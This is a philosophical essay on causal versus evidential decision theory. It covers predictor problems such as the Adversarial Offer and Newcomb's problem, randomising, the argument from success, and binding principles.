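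Joyce and Armendt are answering Andy Egan, who argued that CDT gives bad advice in unstable cases. In one of his examples, Mary is considering shooting a rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. She is well trained and does not expect to shoot, so she thinks that if she did, she would hit. But most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Given Mary's initial credences, CDT recommends shooting, which Egan finds clearly irrational. Armendt replies that once Mary inclines towards shooting, she has evidence that she has the lesion, and CDT then recommends that she refrain. Egan uses what she would believe at that next step to judge the advice CDT gave on her initial credences. After one more step, Mary would expect to refrain and would again think that she would hit if she shot.

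This is a good defence of CDT against the charge that it tells Mary to shoot, but it is less helpful to someone who faces a predictor, because how the agent breaks the tie matters a great deal to him.

### Tossing a coin for the boxes

In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer's deliberation also leads to a tie. Assume, as before, that the seller is right three times in four, and that when she is wrong she is equally likely to have made either of the other two forecasts. If t is the buyer's credence that he will take a particular box, CDT values buying it at

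$1.625 − $1.875 × t

Refusing is worth nothing, and at least one of the boxes always looks like a better choice to him. So at equilibrium he is sure that he will buy a box, and he thinks he is equally likely to take either one. Buying either box is then worth about 69 cents to him.

If he follows the advice to just pick, he may pick a box out of habit or on a whim that the seller can foresee. She will then be right three times in four, and he will lose 25 cents on average even though he deliberated to equilibrium. A buyer who took the first box that looked good would lose the same amount.

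A coin does protect him if she can't predict it. When she expects him to buy a box, exactly one of the two is full, and he finds it half of the time, which gives him an average of

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

If she expected him to refuse, both boxes are full and he gains $2. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that, if the buyer can always randomise unpredictably, taking each box with probability 50% is the only ratifiable option. A buyer who is sure he will toss a coin has no reason to think one box is more likely to be full than the other.

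The seller can't recover her profit by lowering the prize a little, because the coin-tosser still gains on average from any prize above $2. With a prize of $2.22, he gains an average of 11 cents. But she may be able to afford a few such customers. If she loses 50 cents on average to each buyer who tosses a coin and makes 25 cents from each of the others, she profits as long as fewer than a third of her buyers toss coins.

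"Buy whichever box the coin picks" is also a simple rule, since the buyer follows it without comparing the boxes. Unlike with "never buy", the seller can't predict what he will do even if she knows that he follows the rule. However, the usual version of CDT gives him no reason to adopt it. Under that theory, tossing the coin is worth the average of the two purchases, which can't be more than the better one is worth. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a follower of CDT would consider the coin only if he were indifferent between the boxes. Even then, he might break the tie by alphabetical order, which the seller could easily predict. He has a reason to toss the coin only if he also requires his choice to be ratifiable.

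Randomising can also earn an agent slightly more than one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor forecasts whichever choice is more probable, and an agent takes only the opaque box with probability 0.6 and both boxes otherwise. He expects her to take one box and fills the opaque box, so she gets $1,000,000 and has a 40% chance of another $1,000. Nozick ruled this out by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if he expects her to randomise. Neal finds the stipulation unmotivated and compares it to punishing anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating.

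But Neal also shows that randomising can turn Newcomb's problem into a different one. If half of the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, a predictor who can tell the two groups apart is right 80% of the time. A participant who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the predictor expected her to take one box, so the opaque box is full whatever she takes. The prediction is certain to be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both, so she can't use the 80% accuracy to decide which choice is better.

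### Punishing the coin

Predictors can also respond to randomising. In Paul Weirich's version of the Damascus story, if the man randomises, Death will know and will interrupt his own appointments to find him wherever he is. Armendt regards such rules as an artificial restriction on what people may do, but warns against "solving" a problem by giving the agent options that the problem left out.

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two ways for the seller to do what Death does. In the first, she watches the buyer and empties both boxes if she sees him randomise. She might see him take out a coin, or detect the brain activity of somebody reciting "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Tossing a coin now causes him to lose his money, so CDT recommends against it. He is left with the original three options and buys a box.

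The seller doesn't have to be very good at detecting coins. If she notices with probability d, and exactly one box was full to begin with, tossing a coin is worth an average of

(1 − d) × $1.50 − $1

which is positive as long as d is below one third. A buyer who cares about his average winnings would therefore keep tossing coins if she caught him only one time in five. A follower of CDT wouldn't, because even a slight risk of detection makes the coin worse than simply taking the box that looks better to him. If she can foresee which one that is, a small risk of punishment is enough to make him exploitable again.

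The seller's other method is to predict whether the buyer will randomise, and to leave both boxes empty if she expects him to. She can't predict how a coin will land, but she should be able to predict his decision to toss it as well as she predicts any other decision. Tossing a coin is then no more ratifiable than his other options, because if he is sure that he will do it, both boxes are probably empty and he would rather refuse.

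With this second method, the seller may lose a sale because the buyer suspects that both boxes are empty. If r is his credence that she expected him to randomise, his credences that each box is full add up to at least 1 − r instead of at least 1. At least one box is then sure to look worth buying only if r is below one third. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that she could offset his suspicion by increasing the prize. When r is one half, for example, a prize of more than $4 guarantees that at least one box looks worth buying, but she can then count on a profit only if she predicts correctly more than three times in four.

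A defender of flipping a coin could argue that a rational agent should also be able to hide whether she is randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one might as well declare such predictors impossible or irrelevant. Some agents, such as a deterministic program whose source code the seller has read, can't hide this.

### Staying undecided

Schwarz's advice to remain undecided protects the buyer as tossing a coin would, if the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end. If she can, whichever box he ends up with is probably empty, so he should value his indecision at −25 cents. Valued separately, the acts look better to him than remaining undecided, since refusing is worth nothing and buying either box is worth 69 cents. But as soon as he chooses one of the three, another looks better still. Schwarz says that the problem then has no equilibrium. A buyer who valued indecision at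 the average of the two purchases, 69 cents, would find an equilibrium, but would lose 25 cents on average by acting from it.

One might hope to avoid the trouble by using a rule whose advice doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do, and so stays the same throughout her deliberation. Several philosophers, including Gallow, defend such a rule for choices between two acts. The agent supposes that she has chosen the first act and asks how much better or worse it then looks than the second. She does the same for the second act, and chooses whichever act compares more favorably.

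Someone who follows stable advice can still lose money. Suppose the seller offers just one box for $1, puts $3 in it if she expects the buyer to refuse, and is again right three times in four. If he supposes he buys the box, he expects to be 25 cents worse off than if he had refused. If he supposes he refuses, he expects to be $1.25 worse off than if he had bought it. Under the rule, he should therefore buy the box, even though buyers lose 25 cents on average.

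### Newcomb insurance

Neal uses Ahmed's case of Newcomb insurance to argue that a wavering agent could be unpredictable without a coin. The agent first takes either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Before opening the opaque box, she must bet on whether he predicted her choice correctly. A bet that he was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that he was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. He makes no prediction about the bet.

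In Ahmed's original version the transparent box is empty. Neal also considers versions with some money in it. If it contains $40, her total winnings are:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one, bets "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Takes one, bets "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Takes both, bets "right" | $65 | $65 |
| Takes both, bets "wrong" | $215 | $15 |

An agent who compares whole plans by CDT can rule out two of these at once. Whatever the forecast was, taking one box and betting "right" yields $90 less than taking both and betting "wrong". Taking both and betting "right" yields $10 less than taking one and betting "wrong". This leaves the two plans in which she bets "wrong". One of them pays $75 for certain, and the other pays $215 or $15, depending on the forecast. If p is her credence that he expected her to take one box, taking both is better when

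$15 + $200 × p > $75

that is, when p is above 0.3.

Now suppose he is right 80% of the time, and her credence that she will take one box is q. Then p is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q, which equals 0.3 when q is one sixth. Taking one box looks better to her when q is below one sixth, and taking both looks better when q is above it, so she can't settle on either.

Neal asks how a chooser would decide if she may not toss a coin, and imagines a device that forces a decision. A display shows "1" or "2", and pressing a button changes the number. When a timer runs out, the number on the display becomes her choice. She has ten hours to think, and a bell rings when about ten minutes remain, but she can't tell exactly when the timer will stop.

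While the display shows "1" and she leaves it alone, she becomes more confident that she will end up with one box. Once that confidence passes one sixth, taking both boxes looks better and she presses the button. Her confidence then falls until taking one box looks better, and she presses the button again. If she continues, the display shows "1" about a sixth of the time. She therefore ends up with one box about one time in six, and the result is random from her point of view, although she never decided to randomise.

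The predictor would need to know almost to the second when she will press the button to forecast such a choice. The timing may depend on whether she starts thinking about dinner or shifts in an uncomfortable chair, which statistics about similar people would not help him predict. Neal concludes that only a detailed simulation of her thoughts could give the predictor even 80% accuracy, and doubts that such a simulation would be good enough, because her wavering could magnify the smallest inaccuracy.

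The problem requires the predictor to be right 80% of the time about each choice, so he cannot always guess "both". That would make him right five times in six if she kept wavering, but wrong every time she took one box. If she knew that he always guessed "both", she would also stop wavering, since one box and a bet on "wrong" would pay her $75 instead of $15. More generally, she keeps wavering only while her credence that he expected one box stays near 0.3. If his forecast has no connection with when the timer stops, he is right with a probability of 0.3 when she takes one box and 0.7 when she takes both, so his overall accuracy falls short of 0.8 however often she makes each choice.

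Neal infers that forbidding randomisation in this problem amounts to forbidding people to use CDT. He suggests checking whether the same is true of the Adversarial Offer. A buyer with a similar display would keep switching between the two boxes, end up with each about half the time, and gain 50 cents on average from a seller who couldn't predict his choice.

That argument covers only some followers of CDT. The agent must keep reconsidering until the last second, but many people would get tired and just pick, perhaps in a way that someone who knows them could foresee. She also plans to bet "wrong", but once she has taken her boxes she will think the forecast 80% likely to be right and will prefer to bet "right". If she foresees this, she compares $65 for taking both boxes with $125 or −$75 for taking one. Taking one is better only when p is above 0.7, which requires her to be more than five-sixths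 sure that she will take one. Leaning toward either choice then gives her reason to make it, so she can settle on a choice that he may well foresee. And a seller who can't predict where a buyer's display will stop may still predict that the buyer will waver, and leave both boxes empty.

### Problems without a rational option

Factors other than instability also cause trouble. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* centers on a case called Utility Cycle, in which the agent takes one of three boxes whose contents depend on which one a predictor expected her to end up with. If the amount in her box is negative, she has to pay it.

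| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends up with A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Ends up with B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Ends up with C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

The predictor is right 80% of the time and makes each of the two possible errors 10% of the time. After taking a box, she may pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C, or C for A.

Suppose that she has taken A. If she expects to keep it, she compares B with A as follows. B is worth $100 more if the predictor forecast A or B, and $200 less if he forecast C. On average, B is therefore worth

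0.8 × $100 + 0.1 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70

more than A. If she expects to swap, she exchanges the probabilities of forecasts A and B, and the answer is again $70. CDT therefore recommends paying the $60 whatever she expects to do, and the same is true if she started with B or C. Her deliberation is perfectly stable, but she loses by it. Whichever box she ends up with is worth nothing on average, so she is $60 poorer than if she had kept the first one. If she wanted B, she could have taken it at the start for nothing. A follower of EDT keeps the first box and breaks even.

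An unpredictable choice would help here too. If the agent picks her first box with a die roll that the predictor can't foresee, and all three forecasts are equally likely, the next box is worth no more than the one she has, so she keeps her $60.

Gallow thinks that causal decision theorists should accept the loss as an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". Individually rational acts can ruin a community, and an agent who can't bind herself may likewise ruin herself by a series of rational choices. Schwarz agrees that a bad result need not show that any single choice was irrational, but he doubts the comparison. People who all care only about the community's total good don't produce such tragedies, and the agent wants the same total at both stages. He compares the case to Newcomb's problem instead. If the predictor foresees everything, someone who will swap finds $100 in her first box and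 nothing in the next, while someone who will keep her box finds nothing in it and the next one has $100. The predictor has therefore treated followers of causal decision theory worse from the start.

If the agent knows that she will swap, Schwarz finds no equilibrium in the first choice of Utility Cycle, so he is inclined to say that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options there either. He values her indecision at −$160, which is worse than taking any of the boxes. But he counts the $100 bill in the box she gives up as a loss. If the predictor foresees everything, she ends up with an empty box and has lost only the $60 fee. When she is equally inclined towards all three boxes, each is also worth −$60 to her, so her indecision is stable after all.

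The Adversarial Offer is a better example of a problem without an equilibrium, if the seller can predict what the undecided buyer will eventually choose.

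## Whether losing money shows that a way of deciding is irrational

If the seller can foresee how an undecided buyer will choose, the buyer loses 25 cents on average. A buyer who follows EDT, or the rule "never buy", loses nothing. One could argue from this that the first buyer's way of deciding is irrational. Followers of CDT have faced a similar argument about Newcomb's problem since the 1970s. They have a good answer there, but it may not help them against the seller.

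### The argument from success

As Meacham states the argument, if followers of one theory can generally expect to end up richer than followers of another, that is a reason to favour the first theory, though other reasons may outweigh it. The argument is called "Why ain'cha rich?", after the question one-boxers ask two-boxers. Both sides accept that one-boxers end up far richer.

Wells warns that a careless version of the argument assumes what it should prove. It starts from the premise that the rational act is the one with the highest expected return, meaning the highest average winnings among people who perform it. That average is the quantity V that EDT maximises, so no follower of CDT will grant the premise. Wells therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, and the proposed explanation is that they choose rationally.

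Followers of CDT explain one-boxers' greater wealth by saying that they had better options. Wells imagines an observer who puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. If blue-eyed people take one box and green-eyed people take both, the blue-eyed people end up far richer, but only because of their eyes. Each of them would have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. If Newcomb's predictor scans people's brains for a feature that one-boxers tend to have, one-boxers likewise owe their wealth to that feature.

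The comparison does not refute EDT. A follower of EDT who knows her own eye colour would also take both boxes in that case, because her choice gives her no evidence about the box. In Newcomb's problem, her choice does give her such evidence. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis regretfully called the dispute a standoff.

### Acts or theories

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, suggests that the two sides have different experiments in mind. One experiment varies the act while the contents of the boxes stay the same, and everybody gets $1,000 more by taking both. The other varies the theory that people adopt before the predictor examines them. The contents then change too, and people whose theory recommends one box leave with more. Both experiments measure causes and effects, so a one-boxer doesn't have to give up causal reasoning. She also doesn't have to give up smoking in the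 smoking-gene case, since neither her act nor her theory affects her genes.

Greene defends theories that do well in the second kind of experiment and calls them "success-first". False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all keep people from getting what they want, but Greene finds it odd to think that rationality could too. One inspiration for this view is a game of Schelling's, in which two people in separate rooms win a prize if both name the same side of a coin. The payoffs don't favour either side, so standard game theory advises picking at random, which wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and do better than that. Schelling concluded that the rule that works best is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

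Greene argues that a fair comparison of theories requires that the agents' credences match the real chances, that the agents can calculate without limit, and that the payoffs don't refer to the theory an agent follows. A demon who kills everyone who follows CDT breaks the third condition. His killings don't show that CDT is ineffective, just as a poisoner who kills every patient taking a flu medicine doesn't show that the medicine is ineffective. Newcomb's predictor meets the third condition, because he rewards people he expects to take one box, whatever theory leads them to it. Greene therefore rejects the excuse that the predictor rewards irrationality as such. Someone who judges rationality by the effects of acts should accept that rational people end up poorer in this problem.

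The second condition matters for simple rules. Against a predictor who stops simulating after N steps, "always take one box" can beat careful reasoning merely because it is quick. Such a win would not count in the rule's favor in a test of ideal reasoning. But Greene also allows tests in which people have limited time and abilities, and there a quick rule could deserve to win.

Greene's proposal explains why the argument has gone on so long, but a two-boxer can accept all of it without changing her mind. Once the boxes are in front of her, she can ask which act will do her more good, and the first experiment measures that. A theory's success also depends on when people adopt it. Greene says that if the predictor made his forecast before the agent was born, the second experiment tests whatever produced her rather than her theory.

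### A loss the buyer could have refused

A two-boxer never had a chance at the million, but the buyer could have kept his money by not buying. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this makes the loss much harder to excuse. Any theory will do worse than some other theory in a problem that pays people for following the other one, but such problems don't provide a general way to make people give up money they were free to keep.

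But Schwarz argues, using Utility Cycle, that a set-up can put followers of CDT at a disadvantage even when their options at the start are no worse. Something similar is true of the seller's boxes. Assume again that when she is wrong, she is equally likely to have made either of the other two forecasts. The two boxes in front of a buyer who refuses then contain an average of

0.75 × $6 + 0.25 × $3 = $5.25

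between them, while the boxes in front of someone who buys one contain an average of about $3.38. So the seller does treat the two groups differently. However, this doesn't explain why one group ends up poorer. Those who refuse never touch the extra money, and they would leave with just as much if both boxes were empty.

The two cases also differ in what would have happened if people had faced the same boxes and acted differently. In Newcomb's problem, each two-boxer would have been $1,000 poorer if they had taken only one box, whereas the people who buy a box from the seller would have been 25 cents richer, on average, if they had refused. A follower of CDT can correctly add that the buyers would have done better still with the other box, which was full with probability 0.875. But that hardly defends the purchase they made, and the same argument would have applied if they had bought the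 other box instead.

Greene argues that acts are hard to test by experiment in Death in Damascus, because the apparent effects of each act keep changing as the man deliberates, but that theories are still easy to compare. The same is true of the seller's boxes, so a follower of CDT cannot point to a fixed advantage like the $1,000 that two-boxing always brings.

### Wealth and waste

A two-boxer may still want some connection between choosing well and having money. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe looks for one while a one-boxer called Erica raises objections. Chloe first says that an act is irrational if the people who choose it would, on average, have earned more by choosing the alternative in the same circumstances. One-boxing is irrational by this test. But suppose Chloe must open one of two doors, and $100 is behind whichever door the predictor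 did not expect her to open. If he is right 80% of the time, she gets $20 on average from either door and would have got $80 from the other, so opening either door is irrational by the same test.

Chloe eventually settles on the rule that Gallow defends for choices between two acts, which she presents as a way to waste as little as possible. A choice's waste is what its alternative would have earned in the same circumstances, minus what the choice earns. Opening either door wastes $60, so she may choose either. In Newcomb's problem, people who take both boxes have an average of $101,000 in front of them and take it all, while people who take one box have an average of $901,000 and leave $1,000 behind. Chloe compares the people who take one box to someone who has inherited a fortune, whose wealth doesn't show that he invests wisely.

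By this measure, Chloe will sometimes choose an option that leaves her poorer on average. In another game, one envelope contains $20, and a second contains $100 if the predictor expected her to take the first and is otherwise empty. He is right 90% of the time. If she takes the $20, she wastes an average of $70, because the second envelope would have brought her an average of $90. If she takes the second envelope, she gets an average of $10 and wastes only $10, because the first would have brought her $20. So she takes the second envelope and averages half as much as Erica, who takes the $20.

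The measure also favours a seller who offers only one box, since Chloe would buy it. The comparison with an inheritance is less persuasive here. Erica refuses and keeps what she came with, while Chloe loses 25 cents on average. Chloe can consistently call her choice rational, but even by her own measure it has created no wealth.

### How much a Dutch book proves

The 25-cent loss has one weakness as evidence against CDT, which is that it is an expected loss and the two theories disagree about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore added the 20-cent cancellation fee, because a buyer who pays it loses money under either theory's calculation.

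Oesterheld and Conitzer defend Dutch books as evidence about rationality by pointing out that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected value are themselves Dutch books. It would be odd to accept Dutch books as grounds for maximising expected value but reject them elsewhere, though someone may have other reasons for maximising it. Oesterheld and Conitzer also advise caution about any conclusion that depends on a series of decisions. The sure loss requires such a series, while the average loss arises from the Adversarial Offer alone, which involves only one decision, so the two have different weaknesses as evidence of irrationality.

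The force of the complaint about the 20 cents depends on who makes it. If the complaint is only that another choice would have left the buyer better off whatever the boxes contained, a two-boxer can say the same about one-boxing, which forgoes $1,000. A follower of EDT, who leaves that $1,000 behind, therefore can't rely on this complaint alone. She can object that the buyer ends up with less than he started with, which never happens to a one-boxer. The complaint is more awkward when the buyer makes it against himself, because he defends two-boxing with the same kind of reasoning.

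### Which problems are fair tests

The forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone above a minimum level of rationality. It also describes a reward for sincerely believing the conclusion of a bad argument. In both cases people do better by being irrational, so being rewarded cannot be what makes a way of deciding rational.

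Some commenters reply that the demon punishes people for how they think, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will do. This is Greene's third condition, and there is a good reason for it: a theory can recommend a different act if an act brings the punishment, but none of its advice will help if following the theory brings it. The reply does not cover another example in the post, a version of Parfit's story about the man who ignores threats, because the bomb in that example is set off by what the man does.

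Yudkowsky and Soares define a fair problem as one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in that problem. Under this definition, functional decision theory does at least as well as CDT and EDT in fair problems. Schwarz objects that "depend" can mean several things. If it refers to evidence, EDT will often do best. A follower of CDT may say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz doubts that any neutral definition would make functional decision theory the winner.

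The results also depend on which people are compared. Those who pay do better among people a blackmailer is already threatening, but those who would refuse do better among everyone he might have threatened, because he mostly leaves them alone. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent should consider the whole group. But the engineer would also have to consider people who might give followers of functional decision theory only bad options.

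### Fair problems in which EDT loses

Excluding demons who punish a theory as such does not leave one of the two standard theories ahead. Wells describes a problem called Newcomb Coin Toss, in which a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, either for free or, pointlessly, for $3,000. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts which she will do and sets a light:

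- If the box contains the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on.
- If it contains the bill and he expects her to pay $3,000, he leaves the light off.
- In the other two cases, he tosses another fair coin to decide.

She can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 not to see it. If the predictor is infallible and she looks, EDT gives the two options these values:

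| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Takes it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

She will therefore pay $3,000 whatever she sees, because paying is always better news about what is in the box. Before looking, she knows that she would lose an average of $2,000 this way, but would gain an average of $1,000 if she took the box for free. So she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free, and loses an average of $1,000. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains an average of $1,000.

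Nobody in this case has better luck with the box, because the coin gives everyone the same odds. Wells concludes that a follower of EDT cannot explain her poverty the way two-boxers explain theirs. Ahmed objects to the case on the grounds that the two agents have different expectations. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, points out that this objection would also defeat the argument for one-boxing, because a two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty and a one-boxer expects it to be full.

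Weatherson adds a game in which the agents' expectations don't differ in this way. A fair coin lands, and only the agent sees it. She announces "up" or "down", and a predictor who has foreseen her whole strategy guesses how the coin landed. If he has learned nothing from her announcement, he guesses at random. Her payoffs are:

| | He guesses correctly | He guesses wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, says "up" | 40 | 400 |
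| Heads, says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, says "up" | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, says "down" | 44 | 0 |

After heads, everybody says "up". After tails, a follower of EDT expects 44 if she says "down", because the predictor will have foreseen it and will guess correctly. She expects an average of 34 if she says "up", because he will have foreseen that too and will guess at random. So she says "down". Her announcement therefore always reveals how the coin landed, and she earns an average of 42 over the whole game. Under Gallow's version of CDT, the agent says "up" after tails as well, so the predictor always has to guess at random, and she earns an average of 127.

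Most of her advantage comes from the payoff of 400, which she can get only after heads, when both agents say the same thing. If that payoff were below 60, the follower of EDT would be richer, although neither agent would have reason to change what she says after tails. Weatherson concludes that followers of EDT can't consistently use the argument from success, since it sometimes favours their theory and sometimes a rival. The objection doesn't apply to functional decision theory, under which an agent considers which strategy would be best across the whole game, but Weatherson rejects that theory on other grounds. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every fair problem.

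### Blaming the inability to bind oneself

Many of these losses would disappear if the agents could bind themselves. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend Eve, who loses Eden by accepting infinitely many pieces of apple. They argue that rational people who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations. Meacham generalizes this defence into a "Binding Principle": if a theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against it.

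Meacham shows that the principle affects several other debates, beginning with the argument from success. Two-boxers often point out that EDT also loses money in some cases. In a case from Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. A follower of CDT ignores the prediction, bets on the Yankees every time and expects to win $7 over the ten games. A follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox every time, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet costs less, and she expects to lose $7.

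If a follower of EDT could bind herself before hearing from the predictor, she would bind herself to betting on the Yankees and to taking only one box when both are transparent. According to the Binding Principle, neither failure therefore counts against EDT. But binding doesn't help a follower of CDT if Newcomb's predictor made his forecast before she was born. Two-boxers who accept the principle therefore can no longer use their best examples against EDT, but still face the original argument against them.

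By the same principle, it would also be no fault in a theory that it fails to recommend itself. Both CDT and EDT sometimes rank another way of choosing above their own, even for an agent who will stay rational and keep the same values. When the boxes are transparent, for example, EDT ranks always taking one box above what its followers would do. Meacham thinks this is a reason to look for another theory, but the problem disappears for agents who can bind themselves.

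The third debate concerns instability. Meacham imagines the man from Damascus halfway between the two cities, an hour's walk from each. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert then. Each step towards Aleppo makes him more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns back, but the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He wanders for four extra hours, tired and thirsty. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk straight to it, so by the Binding Principle the wasted hours are no objection to CDT.

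Meacham rejects the principle because, as in Eve's case, an agent who can bind herself faces a different problem. So does a man who can toss a coin that Death can't predict. Omniscience would be useful too, but nobody denies that it matters when a theory gives bad advice to people who aren't omniscient. A weaker and more plausible principle is that a bad result counts against no theory if none could avoid it without binding. Wells adds that an inability both groups share can't explain why one does worse than the other.

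Neither principle does much to excuse the buyer. Followers of EDT can't bind themselves on Monday either, and they don't pay the 20 cents, so the weaker principle doesn't excuse him. The stronger one excuses paying the fee but not buying a box. On Monday the buyer would commit to never buying if that were the only commitment on offer, but if he could commit to any course of action, he would choose to buy a box, as policy-CDT recommends.

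Arntzenius and his co-authors draw their lesson from decisions that involve infinities, where they argue that Dutch books have no force, but the seller needs to make only two offers.

### What would settle the dispute

More examples are unlikely to settle whether losing money shows irrationality, because both sides usually agree about who would end up with the money. Each side needs a reason to compare acts or to compare theories that doesn't simply repeat its verdict on Newcomb's problem. Facts about predictors can show how much a rule earns, but they won't provide that reason, because Lewis and Parfit could accept all these facts and still say that following the rule is irrational.

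Some of the rival views depend on the answer more than others. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for functional decision theory largely from how well its followers do, and Gauthier argues for dispositions in the same way. Meacham doesn't need this argument, because he defends his theory by its advice in particular cases. A follower of EDT doesn't need it either, and can defend one-boxing by the evidence that an act provides. Someone who wants only to show that refusing the seller is rational needs a much weaker premise, which even a two-boxer could accept. The premise is that a person who can foresee losing money on an offer, and can keep it by walking away, should walk away.

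## What a predictor can detect, and whether a switch would reach it

The rule "never buy" protects the buyer whatever the seller has forecast. But rules such as taking one box or refusing to pay a blackmailer help only if the predictor foresees that the agent will follow them. Whether such a rule is worth adopting therefore depends partly on how the predictor makes forecasts.

| What the predictor uses | When someone who switches gets a different forecast |
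|---|---|
| The groups she belongs to | If the switch moves her to another group, or if much of her group switches before he collects his data |
| Her past choices | Once she has followed the new rule for long enough |
| A simulation of her reasoning | If the simulation includes whatever leads her to switch |
| Her program's code | If the code he has read already leads to the switch |

### Forecasts from group membership

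Neal describes a predictor who could exist today. The predictor sorts people by ordinary facts, such as where they were born, how tall they are and whether they have taken a philosophy course, and finds out what share of each group takes one box. Asking people what they would do isn't reliable, so he first has to convince a sample of them that they are facing the real problem. Their choices may depend on how accurate he claims to be, so he tries new samples until he finds a level of accuracy that he can both claim and achieve. Neal considers this expensive and dishonest, but possible.

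In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the second group and for a random 13.9% of the first. He is then right 77% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. With the usual prizes, their average winnings are:

| | First group | Second group | Everyone |
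|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $139,000 | $1,000,000 | $770,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $140,000 | $1,001,000 | $231,000 |

Overall, one-boxers win more than three times as much as two-boxers, but within each group two-boxers win $1,000 more. One-boxers win more overall because nearly three-quarters of them come from the second group.

Suppose a member of the first group switches to one-boxing after the predictor has examined her. She is still in the first group, so the chance that her opaque box is full is still 13.9%, and switching costs her $1,000. Switching a year earlier would not have helped either, unless enough of her group had done the same before the predictor took his sample.

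Neal concludes that she should take both boxes. A follower of EDT who doesn't know which group she is in will disagree, because taking one box is a sign that she belongs to the second group. Functional decision theory may not support taking one box. This predictor has no model of her reasoning, so she can suppose that her decision procedure had a different output without supposing that his forecast changed. His forecast would change only if the people in his sample had also chosen differently, a supposition Neal finds extravagant.

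He also describes a simpler problem in which the predictor makes a single forecast for everybody. Every opaque box is full if most people would take one box, and empty otherwise, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. But each person takes their own choice as a sign of what the majority does, so one-boxers expect the opaque box to be full and two-boxers expect it to be empty. EDT therefore still recommends taking one box to anyone who considers herself typical.

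A little evidence suggests that sorting people in this way could work. Neal discusses a 1992 experiment in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and 65% took one box. No such program existed, but the experimenters later found a simple rule, based on those answers, that would have been right about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures are probably too high, because the experimenters picked the rule to fit the same 40 people. Only about a dollar was at stake, so people also had little reason to think hard.

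### What the agent knows about herself

Neal's condition that an agent's private knowledge should not affect her trust in the forecast is hard to meet exactly, because people know a lot about themselves that this predictor does not. For example, an agent may know that she has read Nozick's paper, or that she developed a headache while deliberating.

Neal calculates how much such a fact might matter when the predictor is right 70% of the time and uses two equally common categories. The agent starts with no idea how the predictor's categories or her private fact relate to people's choices. If half the population shares the fact, her credence that he is right about her stays at 0.7. If only one person in five shares it, her credence falls to about 0.56, because most of his correct predictions could have been about the other four.

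Even 0.56 is well above the 0.5005 at which EDT starts to recommend one box. EDT and CDT would agree only if the agent were almost certain that the forecast reveals nothing about people like her. Someone who switches at the last minute, because of an argument she has just invented, might be that certain. If she thinks that nobody in the predictor's sample was moved by anything similar, her choice is no evidence about the box, and EDT also recommends taking both. Her switch doesn't change the forecast, and knowing how unusual the switch is can remove even the evidential reason for making it. The predictor can make this less likely by keeping his categories secret, or by using categories so narrow that her peculiarity is common in one of them.

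Secrecy matters even more to a seller who sorts buyers into categories. If a buyer learns that the seller usually expects people like him to take the first box, he can buy the second, which is probably full. EDT also recommends buying the second box, because he already knows the forecast.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, deny that a late change of mind can be independent of the forecast. They accept that the agent should take both boxes if the predictor has just been lucky. But if his success is not luck, something about her must lead to her final choice in a way he can detect, even if she changes her mind several times first. A rational person's decisions fit with her other beliefs and desires, so the state of mind he examined is a cause of both her choice and his forecast.

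They compare the choice to the end of a golf swing. If a golfer intends to stop swinging as soon as the ball has left the club, her swing goes wrong from the start and she keeps hitting bad shots. This happens even if an injured shoulder gives her a reason to stop, and even though nothing she does after the ball has left can affect its flight.

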